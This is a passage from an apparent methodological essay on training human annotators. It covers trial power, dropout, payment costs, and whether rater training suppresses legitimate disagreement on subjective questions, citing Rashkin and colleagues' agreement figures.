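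A trial of this size could detect a gain like the one practice examples produced in Clark and colleagues' experiment. With only 30 people per group, researchers could reliably detect a rise of about 10 points, from 70% to 80%, but would probably miss a rise of 5 points.

Dropout could still distort the result, as it might have among Doroudi and colleagues' web searchers. In Le and colleagues' experiment, 25 of the 42 people who came to the task with even training qualified, compared with 17 of the 41 with realistic training, so the two accuracy figures cover quite different shares of those who arrived.

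Researchers should report how many people started, finished and took each test, and pay people to take the tests even if they quit the training. If a fifth still missed the tests, the trial would need to start with about 153 people per group. At three hours each and $20 an hour, paying them would cost about $18,000, or 7% of what POLLUX spent on its main annotation. A large project could afford that, and the result would be useful to many others.

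### Whether training erases disagreement

Some people would object to the whole programme because it teaches everyone to give the same answers. If two careful raters disagree about whether a reply is rude, users will disagree too, and training the raters until they agree hides that disagreement without making either of them right. Gold items make this worse because a rater can lose the job for an unusual but reasonable opinion.

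The objection holds for only some questions. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, people who had passed the same quiz agreed almost perfectly on whether a piece of feedback praised a story or suggested changes (alpha = 0.95), but very little on whether a story described as perfect needed no changes (alpha = 0.15). More training might raise the second figure, but mostly by teaching people the researchers' taste in stories. The researchers instead attributed the disagreement to the question being subjective, and averaged three people's answers.

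Averaging also loses information. If two people think a story is finished and one doesn't, the average of 0.67 doesn't show who disagreed or why. A project that needs those details should keep every answer and the reason for it. Rashkin and colleagues also used agreement with other annotators as one of their quality checks, which could single out people for holding minority opinions. They reviewed the outliers' work by hand before removing anyone, and any project using such a check should do the same.

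Erasing disagreement does little harm for the library notice, because the notice either supports a claim or doesn't, and a grader who accepts an invented refund has made a mistake. Graders should still be able to challenge a gold answer. If 12 of the 30 independently give the same "wrong" score, the experts may be mistaken, or the rubric may allow both readings.

If the project's staff also want to know whether a reply is rude, they should ask graders that as a separate question, as Coyne advises, without using expert scores or gold items. They could still repeat some items to check that graders were paying attention.

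Keeping the questions apart may not be enough, because people who have spent three hours learning to match an expert might keep trying to guess what the designers want. The trial could test for this by asking both groups ten questions of taste that neither had trained on. If answers varied less in the full-program group than in the other group, the training would have changed opinions it was supposed to leave alone.
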